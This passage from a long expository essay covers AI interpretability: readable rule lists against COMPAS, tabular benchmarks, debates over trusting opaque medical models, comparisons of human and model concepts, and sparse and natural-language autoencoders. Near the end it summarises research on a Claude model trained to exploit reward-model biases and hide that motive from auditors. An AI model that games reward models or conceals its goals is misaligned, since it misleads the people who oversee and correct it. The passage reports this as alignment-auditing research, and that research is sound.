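2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences meets the second condition, so the model predicts an arrest. He can see that one offence fewer would have changed the prediction, and he can object if one of the two on his record isn't his.

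The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the lowest value of

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Suppose three rules misclassified 34% of people and four rules misclassified 33.5%. With the penalties added, the totals would be 0.37 and 0.375, so the program would keep the shorter list. Checking every possible list could take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found this list and proved it was the best of its kind in under a minute.

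According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms on the Broward County data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms also create more chances for typing errors. If clerks enter each factor wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error is about 73% for 130 factors (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3% for three.

The comparison has limited relevance to learned patterns. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. It is a black box because the company keeps it secret, which is the first of Burrell's three obstacles. Replacing it with three rules therefore does not show that three rules could replace a complicated neural network. Matching COMPAS may not be a high standard either. Von Eschenbach (2021, *Transparency and the Black Box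 Problem*) mentions an analysis that found COMPAS no more accurate or fair than human judgement.

A readable rule can still be unfair. The list openly treats young men as likely offenders, and it predicts arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as what defendants do. But because the list is readable, a defendant's lawyer can see this and argue about it.

### What readability costs

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables whose columns represent things people understand, like age or blood pressure. She found that complicated methods often do no better than simple ones on such data when it is well prepared. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance more by reading the models,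 finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

For many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a large and varied set probably includes at least one model simple enough to read. Carter's image networks fit the first part of this argument, since networks of similar accuracy relied on different pixels. But people could not read any of them, so having many good models does not guarantee a readable one.

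Until recently, the evidence on tabular data supported her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Larger comparisons since then have been less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 that represented realistic tasks, and ranked 16 methods with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one method's rating is D points higher than another's, it should do better on a share of datasets equal to

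1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model of the kind Caruana and colleagues used, had a rating of 1,292, compared with 1,569 for a neural network called RealMLP and 919 for a linear model. By the formula, the readable model should beat the linear model on about 90% of datasets but the neural network on only about 17%. These ratings show how often a method wins, not by how much. On the pneumonia data, the best and worst methods in the table above were less than 0.02 apart, and many of the losses could be equally small.

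Black boxes have improved since then. *TabAbax* (2026) includes TabArena's ranking as of October 2026, when the leaders were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. One of them, TabFM, had a rating of 1,781, while a well-tuned version of the boosted-tree method LightGBM had 1,411 and ranked 25th of 99. That difference means TabFM should beat LightGBM on about 89% of datasets. Rudin used boosted trees as her example of the best available accuracy, so a readable model that only matches them is no longer as accurate as the best black boxes.

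*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. But Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models did best on small tables, so additive models may already have lost this advantage.

Even models classed as readable may be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the graphs in Explainable Boosting Machines are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. He restricts every graph for a pair of features to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair graphs. Accuracy still depended on how many graphs a person had to inspect, so requiring graphs that people could use brought back part of the trade-off between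 accuracy and readability.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables of data. Explainable Boosting Machines and programs that search for a formula did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, the best method varied from table to table, and no property of the tables that the researchers measured reliably predicted which method would be best. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to train. The researchers compared readable methods only with each other and judged simplicity by the structure of the models, without asking people to read them.

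Developers can also make a neural network partly readable. *XNNTab* (2025) does this for tabular data by splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder. Its model was as accurate as ordinary black boxes on some datasets and slightly less accurate on others.

Rudin accepts that deep networks are much better than simple models for images, and proposes building the explanation into the network. In one design, the network finds parts of training photographs that are typical of each kind of bird, such as a sparrow's head or throat. It then classifies a new photograph by adding up how similar its parts are to these prototypes. This sum actually produces the answer, and the network was about as accurate as the original networks. However, training also determines what counts as similar. The network could match two heads because of a texture that people can't see, of the kind Ilyas and colleagues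 described, while the user assumes that it matched the beaks.

Rudin's claim doesn't extend to language models, because their input is free text rather than a table of meaningful columns, and nobody has built a readable model that can do what a chatbot does. Her argument still applies to some uses of chatbots. She proposes that organisations should not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well, or should at least have to report how well readable models perform. Under the stricter proposal, a court that wanted to predict rearrests with a chatbot would first have to show that the chatbot did better than the three rules.

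### Reliability without understanding

On one view, people have good reason to rely on a model if careful testing shows that it is reliable, even if nobody understands how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals can use black-box models just as medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists found out how it relieves pain. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view in 2021.

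Several doctors and computer scientists make the same case in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. Regina Barzilay of MIT points out that clinicians use MRI without understanding it. She helped build a model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms, and it did much better than the standard method on about 4,000 women. Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, is less worried about opacity than about the lack of figures on how often such models miss a disease or raise a false alarm over time.

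The comparison with scanners is weaker than the one with aspirin. Most doctors can't explain how a scanner works, but physicists and engineers can, and they know when its images will be misleading, whereas nobody understands a deep network that well. The comparison with aspirin depends on how well the models are tested, and many medical models have been tested poorly. Undark cites a review of 69 studies in which deep-learning models did as well as health professionals, but few of the studies compared the two on the same data. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that medical datasets are often cobbled together from several sources and may not represent any real group of patients.

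Von Eschenbach argues instead that trust requires more than reliability. You can rely on a barista to make good coffee without trusting her in any deeper sense. To trust someone, you also need good reason to believe that they will act on your behalf, and therefore some insight into how and why they act. A client who cares about the climate would feel betrayed if a broker invested their money in coal, even if the investment earned a good return. Von Eschenbach concludes that people cannot properly trust an opaque system, however reliable it is.

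Von Eschenbach's example doesn't quite support this conclusion. The client could discover the betrayal by reading a list of the investments, without knowing the broker's thoughts. This suggests that people need to know what a system does and what it aims for, but not how it works. Von Eschenbach ultimately places trust in the people and institutions around a system.

### A test that the asthma model would pass

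Testing is a weaker basis for trust when conditions change after the test. Rudin mentions a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine. Such a network can do well at the hospital that supplied the images and badly at one with different equipment. Newer systems have a similar weakness. *TabAbax* lists among its limitations the risk that mislabelled or unrepresentative example rows make predictions worse without warning.

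The asthma pattern is a harder case, because using the model would itself change the conditions. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when hospitals send them to intensive care, and that 15% would die at home. (Both figures are invented.) A model trained on hospital records predicts 5%. If researchers test it on other patients from the same hospitals, it will be right, because those patients also received intensive care. The test measures

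P(death | asthma, usual care)

but a doctor who is deciding whether to send someone home needs

P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

As *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains, asthmatics are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. Deleting the asthma term would probably make the pneumonia model slightly less accurate on the old records, so the dangerous version, which keeps the term, would score higher on an ordinary test. Benchmarks have the same limitation. Erickson and colleagues deliberately left out datasets in which conditions change between training and use, so their ratings measure how much accuracy readable models lose but not how much safer they might be.

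A defender of testing can reply that this was the wrong test, and that researchers should test the decision as well as the prediction. For instance, they could let randomly chosen hospitals use the model and count the deaths. Such a trial could reveal the problem, but asthmatic patients might die during it. The team in the 1990s was planning a clinical trial and rejected the neural networks as too risky to include.

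Simpler tests might have found the asthma pattern without harming anyone. In Undark's article, Anna Goldenberg, who works on a model that predicts cardiac arrest, suggests running a system on current patients without showing doctors its predictions. This alone would not expose the pattern, because asthmatics would still go to intensive care and survive. But researchers could also look for patients whom the model rated low-risk and doctors had rushed to intensive care, and asthmatics would stand out. Goldenberg also describes doctors trying out cases on a system to see how it decides. They could enter the same patient with and without asthma and see that the predicted risk was lower with asthma.

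People can probe a complete black box in this way, so the asthma example doesn't prove that hospitals need readable models. But the probing is easy only because the pneumonia data have 46 named features, and a computer can check all 1,035 pairs of them. An X-ray has no such list, and Gichoya's team tried many changes to X-rays without finding what revealed a patient's race. Probing therefore works best on tables, which is also where readable models are easiest to build.

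### Do people meet the standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for transparency may involve a double standard. People can't report how they reach their own decisions. A radiologist who sees a tumour can point to a shadow, but she can't describe how her visual system picked it out. If we accept her judgement because of her training and record, it seems inconsistent to reject a machine with a better record because it can't describe its process either.

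The argument works against anyone who demands a complete account of how a machine works, but it leaves out some advantages that people have. A radiologist's colleagues share most of her concepts, so they have some idea of which images will confuse her. Human concepts are little help in predicting a machine's mistakes, such as when a network labelled a panda a gibbon. Radiologists also make different mistakes from each other, while hospitals that use the same model will share its mistakes. Institutions also put checks on human judgement. Courts require judges to give reasons and allow appeals, partly because people are opaque.

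The argument also does not address Rudin's main point, which compares a black box with a readable model that could do the same job. If such a model exists and is equally accurate, the opacity of radiologists' judgments is no reason to choose the black box.

### Explanation as communication

Esposito (2021), in *Transparency versus explanation*, also starts from the fact that people can't see into each other's minds, but she concludes that explanations are for keeping communication going. A sociologist, she builds on the work of Niklas Luhmann, a German theorist who described society as made up of communication, not of people or their thoughts. When someone explains a decision, the listener gets a new statement that fits the question, and can accept it, object or ask something else. The listener learns nothing about the speaker's neurons and often little about how the speaker reached the decision.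 Luhmann called explanations "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity".

Esposito proposes that machines should explain themselves by responding to people's questions, an exchange she calls "artificial communication". She argues that algorithms have succeeded because their designers stopped trying to reproduce human thinking, so it is hopeless to expect people to follow what deep networks do, but people can still get useful information from them. A doctor, a patient and a hospital manager who ask why a pneumonia model gave a certain score might each need a different answer. The machine should reformulate its explanation for each of them and respond to further questions, so that they keep a form of control suited to their situation.

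*Mind the Gap! Bridging Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Human Understanding* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) applies the same theory to current explanation software. Keenan and Sokol point out that people prefer dialogue, while most software gives one fixed explanation. They consider communication successful if people can accept or reject new information with enough confidence for the situation, even if nobody understands it perfectly.

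This account describes human explanations well, and it explains why people are not satisfied with a printout of every weight. It also raises a concern missing from the other two views. Esposito argues that a machine may explain too much and too precisely in law, where arguments need some ambiguity so that people can interpret and contest them.

A reformulation can be false. Esposito accepts that an explanation will come from a different process than the decision did, and she writes that the user's understanding doesn't have to relate to the machine's processes. Suppose a doctor asks why an asthmatic patient has a low score, and the system replies that the patient is young and has a normal temperature. Both facts may be true and may have lowered the score, but the answer omits the asthma, which could kill the patient. If the doctor then asks whether asthma mattered, a system that only produces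 plausible answers could say no.

Keenan and Sokol also see this problem, although they share her theory. They warn that explanations added after the fact can look plausible but be wrong, and note that experts prefer readable models when the stakes are high. In Undark's article, Lipton complains that researchers often pick the explanation that resembles what they hoped to see.

Human explanations can also be false, but people can test them. A lawyer can cross-examine a witness, compare the answers with other evidence and hold the witness to an earlier statement. Esposito could say that users should be able to do the same with machines. But questions expose a false answer only if the replies depend on something other than the speaker's fluency, and language models sometimes give reasons that did not produce their answers. A doctor who can change the asthma entry and see the new score has a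 check that asking for more text does not provide.

An explanation seems to have to meet some standard of truth to give users control. It should correctly predict how the output would change if the input changed, but it need not describe the machine's internal steps. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" and "the score would be higher without the asthma" can both meet this standard. Esposito's theory allows for such a requirement but doesn't supply one.

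### Where the three views disagree

A hospital choosing a pneumonia system would get different advice from each side. Suppose a black box has reduced deaths in a large randomised trial but gives no reasons. London's argument supports using it. Rudin would first want to know whether a readable model could do as well, and Esposito would object that the system gives doctors and patients no explanation they can question. If the hospital had a readable model that researchers had tested only on old records, Rudin would value the chance to inspect and correct it, while London would still want evidence that it works in practice. A black box with fluent explanations that don't match its computation could fit Esposito's description of communication. Rudin would consider it dangerous, and London would think the explanations added nothing to the evidence from testing.

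The dispute between Rudin and the defenders of testing is mostly about facts. If a readable model is as accurate as the black box, someone who cares only about reliability has no reason to prefer the black box. The two sides disagree when the black box is more accurate. The choice then depends on how many patients the extra accuracy would save and how many might die from errors caused by patterns that testing missed. The first number is easier to estimate because benchmarks and trials measure accuracy, whereas nobody can count undiscovered patterns.

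Rudin and Esposito agree that an explanation added to a model does not describe what the model computed. Rudin concludes that people should not rely on such explanations for serious decisions, while Esposito considers them no worse than the explanations people give each other. Who is right about a particular system depends on whether its users can catch a false explanation by questioning it before they act.

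## Do models and people sort the world the same way?

Comparing models with each other cannot show whether they sort the world as people do, because models also share patterns that people don't have, such as non-robust features and the machine-only synonym "lack". Evidence that models converge on human concepts therefore has to come from people and models sorting the same items.

### Choosing the odd one out

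A common test presents three objects and asks which is least like the other two. Researchers don't have to decide in advance whether colour, use or kind should count, and the third object provides the context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks, a narrower category than food. The similarity of two objects is how often people keep them together, averaged over many third objects.

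The usual set of objects, called THINGS, has 1,854 members, which form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Researchers have about 4.7 million human choices, or 0.44% of the total. To estimate the rest, they give every object a list of numbers, none below zero, and calculate the similarity s of two objects by multiplying their lists position by position and adding up the products. The probability that someone picks object k as the odd one out among i, j and k is then

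P(k) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

In an invented example, the three positions stand for food, drink and furniture. Tomato is (2, 0, 0), milk is (1, 2, 0), table is (0, 0, 2) and wine is (0.5, 2, 0). Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2, and both have a similarity of 0 with table, so table is the odd one out with a probability of 79%. If wine replaces table, milk and wine have a similarity of 4.5, and tomato becomes the odd one out with a probability of 90%.

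Nobody chooses in advance what the positions stand for. Training finds lists that make the recorded choices probable, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero. Researchers then look at the objects with the highest values in each position, which they call a dimension, and try to name what those objects have in common, such as being animals. The same procedure works on a model's choices, so researchers can compare the model's dimensions with human ones.

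People often disagree about triplets, so even the best possible prediction of a single person's choice is right only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

### What ChatGPT and Gemini treat as similar

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices each from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. ChatGPT received the objects' names and short descriptions, and Gemini received photographs. They kept 66 dimensions for each model, the same number an earlier study had found for people. Of these, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. All three sets included dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport.

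Du and colleagues call a correlation above 0.4 strong, but that standard is lenient, because at 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The agreement on broad categories is more convincing. The researchers used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories, such as food and vehicles. The human dimensions gave the right category for 87.1% of objects, ChatGPT's for 83.4% and Gemini's for 78.3%. Chance would give about 10%.

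The human choices also produced dimensions for white, red and black, which neither model had. ChatGPT's missing colours are partly a result of the test, because the descriptions in it covered each kind of object in general and left out the colour of the one in the photograph. Gemini was given the photographs, so its missing colours are harder to explain, and it did have dimensions for shape and texture. ChatGPT made some finer distinctions than people, for example between livestock and wild animals or between vegetables and fruit. People can tell these apart too, but the distinctions mattered less to their choices.

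*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* counts this study as evidence that models and people organise objects in similar ways. The evidence is good for broad kinds of object, but both models are now old. A small comparison on 2,171 triplets found that GPT-4's choices also differed noticeably from people's. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations from language models predicted human odd-one-out choices less accurately than disagreement among people would allow.

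### The same choice for different reasons

A model can choose the same object as a person for a different reason. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for such cases in image networks, mainly VGG-16, which was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. VGG-16 cannot answer questions, so they calculated its choices from the activations in its second-to-last layer. For each triplet of photographs, they paired the two with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. They used 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects.

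This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for the human choices. The network's similarities between objects had a correlation of 0.55 with the human ones. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people, then judged whether each one was mainly about appearance or meaning. Human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being food. Many more of the network's dimensions were about appearance, such as being round, or mixed the two.

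Dimensions with the same label also differed between people and the network. The network had one that people would call "animal", and common checks supported that label. Heat maps highlighted relevant parts of the photographs, and images the researchers generated to maximise a dimension fitted its label. But some photographs of animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and wire mesh, which often appear near animals, scored high.

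In many triplets the network and people made the same choice for different reasons, because different dimensions produced it, and you cannot see this from a single score such as 0.55. The finding concerns judgements of similarity, and Mahner and colleagues accept that people may rely more on appearance when recognising objects. VGG-16 is also an old design, but the researchers found the same preference for appearance in four other networks, although it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from images paired with text.

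More varied training seems to bring models closer to people, at least in the easy cases. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), networks trained only on ImageNet made many errors even on triplets where people's choices should be very consistent, while networks trained on images with text, or on a much larger photo collection, made almost none. How well a network did also depended on the concept.

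### Smells and movements

Language models learn mostly from text, which describes some properties better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the ratings with those from two surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. For "flower", a rater might judge how much people experience it by smelling or by moving the torso.

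For each scale, the researchers calculated how well one person's ratings matched another's, and how well a model's matched a person's. They counted the model as matching people if its agreement with them was not detectably lower than their agreement with each other.

| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
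| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 succeeded on any of the sensory and motor scales, and the other three models failed all 33 of their comparisons. Training on images may partly explain this. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales that people's ratings link to vision, and the strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for only 26%. The models also differ in other ways, and Xu and colleagues had little information about how the companies trained them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

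The instructions make even the successes harder to interpret. The prompt for excitement asked how arousing "human beings think each word is", so a model could score well by predicting survey answers. Doing so shows knowledge of human concepts, but the model may not use those concepts for other tasks.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) avoids part of this problem by having models list a concept's properties themselves. It repeated two cognitive science experiments with 21 frontier and open language models and found a large, consistent gap between models and people in how they connect abstract concepts to experience. When people describe abstract nouns, they often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The study also found features inside Gemma models related to the senses, internal states and social life. A model may therefore encode such properties without mentioning them when describing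 a concept, which could explain why it does better on rating scales, where the property is named and the model only has to give a number.

### Categories without typical members

People also see some members of a category as more typical than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin as a bird. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models share this structure, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s psychology experiments. They took embeddings from more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion weights, and used k-means, a standard procedure, to sort the items into as many groups as people had.

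On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, every model's groups matched the human categories better than chance, with an average of about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed embedding, came close to the best results of current open models. Broad human categories therefore seem fairly easy to learn from text. But if models converge on human concepts as they grow, the larger ones should have scored higher.

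To test typicality, the researchers ranked words by how close their embeddings were to that of their category, such as whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was, and compared the ranking with people's ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best generally did worse on typicality than the models' input embeddings.

This is a demanding test of what a model knows about birds, because distance from the word "bird" reflects many things besides typicality. A model could place "robin" far from "bird" and still answer correctly when asked which of two birds is more typical. The result concerns how embeddings are arranged, and Shani and colleagues could not include closed models such as GPT-5, whose embeddings they could not access.

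### Do models compress more than people?

A category saves effort by treating different things alike, but it loses some of the differences between them. Shani and colleagues measured this trade-off by adding two costs:

score = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's category gives you about which item someone has in mind. If eight items are split into two groups of four, knowing the category narrows eight possibilities to four, so complexity is 1 bit. It is 3 bits if every item has its own group, and 0 if all eight share one. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. β determines how much spread counts in the score, and the researchers set it to 1. A lower score means more efficient categories.

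A hypothetical model places robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5 and seal at 6. People group the three birds together and leave the seal on its own. That grouping has a complexity of 0.81 bits and a spread of 3.5, which add up to a score of 4.31. Pairing the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the seal raises the complexity to 1 bit but cuts the spread to 0.25, for a score of 1.25. Lower scores are more efficient, so by this measure the second grouping is much more efficient than the human one.

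The groups found in the models' embeddings always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning and help with flexible reasoning.

However, the comparison favours the models. K-means forms groups with a small spread, and spread is one of the two things the score penalises. In the example, it would put the penguin with the seal for that reason. Human categories did not develop to be compact in a model's embeddings, so they would probably score worse even if people compressed just as much by their own standards. A fairer test would measure the spread of human categories using human similarity judgements. The result shows only that human categories are not the most compact way to divide up these embeddings.

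### Training on human judgements

Developers can try to train away differences between models and people. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this for image networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, they first adjusted one network's embeddings until its odd-one-out choices resembled those people had made for THINGS. This "teacher" network matched 61.7% of human choices, compared with a limit of 66.67%. The researchers then used it to label a large number of triplets made from ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce its choices and its degree of certainty in them.

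The researchers tested the networks on new judgements. The Decoder's *Human aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* reports that these came from 473 people. Some triplets required comparisons between very different kinds of things, some required fine distinctions within a category, and some contained two members of one category and one item from outside it.

| Comparison | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
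|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The networks could exceed the agreement among people because the correct answer was the majority's choice, and individuals often chose differently. Before the training, the weakest network was barely better than guessing on broad comparisons. For example, it placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, it placed them near other animals.

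The training also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. On broad comparisons, the triplets the networks were less certain about were now more often the ones people took longer to answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better image networks had before the training, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones, so learning from language as well as images had not been enough to close the gap.

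The retrained networks were also better at other tasks. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave them one labelled photograph per class and tested them on the rest, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose when the test photographs came from different subgroups than the training photographs, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of natural photographs that networks often get wrong. Human groupings therefore seem to contain information useful for recognition that the networks had not learned by themselves. Some of the improvement may also come from the teacher network, which was already strong before it was adjusted. The difficult photographs were unaltered, so these results don't show whether the training removes non-robust features.

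The networks' representations also became more similar to each other. Learning from people can therefore make models converge.

### How far the answer depends on the method

Different reasonable tests of a person's concepts should give roughly the same results. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that tests of GPT-3 did not. The researchers compared lists of features, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. Similarities from one of GPT-3's tasks explained 69% to 82% of the variation in the human results, but less than half of the variation in GPT-3's own results on other tasks. A high match on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable human-like concept. GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models may be more consistent.

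How closely a model appears to match people also depends on whether researchers ask it questions or measure its activations. Du and colleagues tried both on Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts images. Its answers correlated at 0.70 with human similarity judgments, while distances between its activations correlated at 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Studies that rely on activations or embeddings, as Mahner's and Shani's did, could therefore underestimate how closely a model's answers would match people's.

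Brain scans offer another way to compare models with people. In most of these studies, people read or listen while a scanner records their brain activity. Researchers give a model the same material and fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's activations. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that models and brains may share abstract structure, with larger models generally giving better predictions. One of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and found that, after accounting for the length of the activations, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Longer activations give the formula more numbers to predict from, and they also inflate some similarity scores between models.

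### What would settle the question

Language models match people's judgments best on broad kinds of objects, less well on which members are typical, and least well on properties people know through their senses and movements. Image networks trained to classify recognise category boundaries well but do poorly on comparisons between distant kinds of things. This may be because a network trained to tell a lizard from a snake is not rewarded for placing both closer to a fish than to a leaf. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text that describes lizards, snakes and fish as animals.

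Neither the convergence view nor the foreign-pattern view predicts this mixture by itself. Average agreement is a poor way to choose between them, because a model can raise its average on easy triplets while still differing from people on the rest. A better experiment would look for triplets on which nearly all people choose one object and nearly all unrelated models choose another. Such conflicts should be rare, and rarer still in more capable models, if models converge on human concepts, but they should persist or increase if models share concepts that people lack.

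Researchers could start with the triplets that Du and colleagues gave to ChatGPT and Gemini, but they would need many people to judge each one to check that people agree. They would also need current models and new objects, because models may have seen the published human data during training. The conflicts should appear in both the models' answers and their activations, so that they don't depend on one method. If most conflicts involved colour, smell or movement, models might lack human experience, and training on richer input should reduce the disagreement. Conflicts that remained after such training would be stronger evidence that models have concepts of their own.

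## Can a model's internal states be put into sentences?

Sorting tests show which items a model groups together, but two systems can make the same choice for different reasons, as VGG-16 and people did. To find the reasons, researchers have to describe the activations behind the choice. Some hold that a long enough description in ordinary language can capture any machine concept, while Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will need new words. Several methods now turn activations into labels, paragraphs or lists of words, and their results show how well existing language can describe those activations.

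### Why single units rarely match words

Naming each unit, the simplest approach, works no better in language models than it did in the digit network. An activation in a language model usually contains several thousand numbers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that a concept usually spreads over many of these numbers, and that a single number may be used in several unrelated computations.

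A likely reason is superposition, which means that a model encodes more features than its activations have numbers. Each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern across all the numbers, and the model adds up the patterns of the features that are present. Suppose an activation has only two numbers but has to encode three features:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 1 | 0 |
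| Tuesday | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the first number is −0.5, the text could be about Tuesday or in French, so no single word fits that unit. But a reader can still check the whole activation for a feature by multiplying it by the feature's pattern, number by number, and adding up the products. For a text about Tuesday, this gives about 1 for Tuesday and −0.5 for each of the others, so a reader who ignores negative results gets the right answer.

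The scheme gets worse as more features occur together. A French text about rabbits gives the activation (0.5, −0.87), and both features now score 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their patterns cancel out to (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at a time, which is plausible for language because most passages are unrelated to most topics.

### Splitting activations into labelled parts

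A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the separate features. It learns a large set of patterns d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds each activation h from a few of them. Training reduces

‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

The first part is the rebuilding error, and the second is a penalty on the strengths aᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero. The penalty matters because different mixtures can give the same activation. In the example, one unit of Tuesday gives (−0.5, 0.87), but so does a mixture of one unit of rabbit, two of Tuesday and one of French. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty steers training toward the first.

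The learned features have no names, so another language model usually reads the passages in which a feature was most active and writes a label for it. The label may therefore describe only the clearest cases. Mahner and colleagues found this problem in their network's "animal" dimension, which also gave high scores to cages and wire mesh.

A feature can also be missing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point to unpredictable gaps in what sparse autoencoders cover. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden motive. Its training texts included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. One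 was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

The researchers asked an AI agent to find the root cause of this behaviour. Access to a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The autoencoder supplied features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, which was exploiting the known errors of reward models. In an earlier version of the test, agents had succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included documents about the invented study and failed when it did not. Correctly labelling each habit was therefore not enough to explain the behaviour, and ordinary English can easily express the missing concept.

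### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the fixed set of features with free text. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Each round of training has four steps:

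1. The software records an activation from a middle or late layer while the original model reads a text.
2. The verbaliser receives a prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. It writes a few short paragraphs, fewer than 500 tokens in all.
3. The reconstructor reads the description, but not the original text, and produces a list of numbers.
4. The software measures the squared difference between this list and the original activation, and adjusts both models to reduce it.

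The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbaliser can't because gradients don't pass back through the separate tokens of a sentence. Instead, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more probable.

The score for a set of activations is the share of their variation that the method recovers:

score = 1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation)

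If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the autoencoder's error were 0.24, the score would be 0.7.

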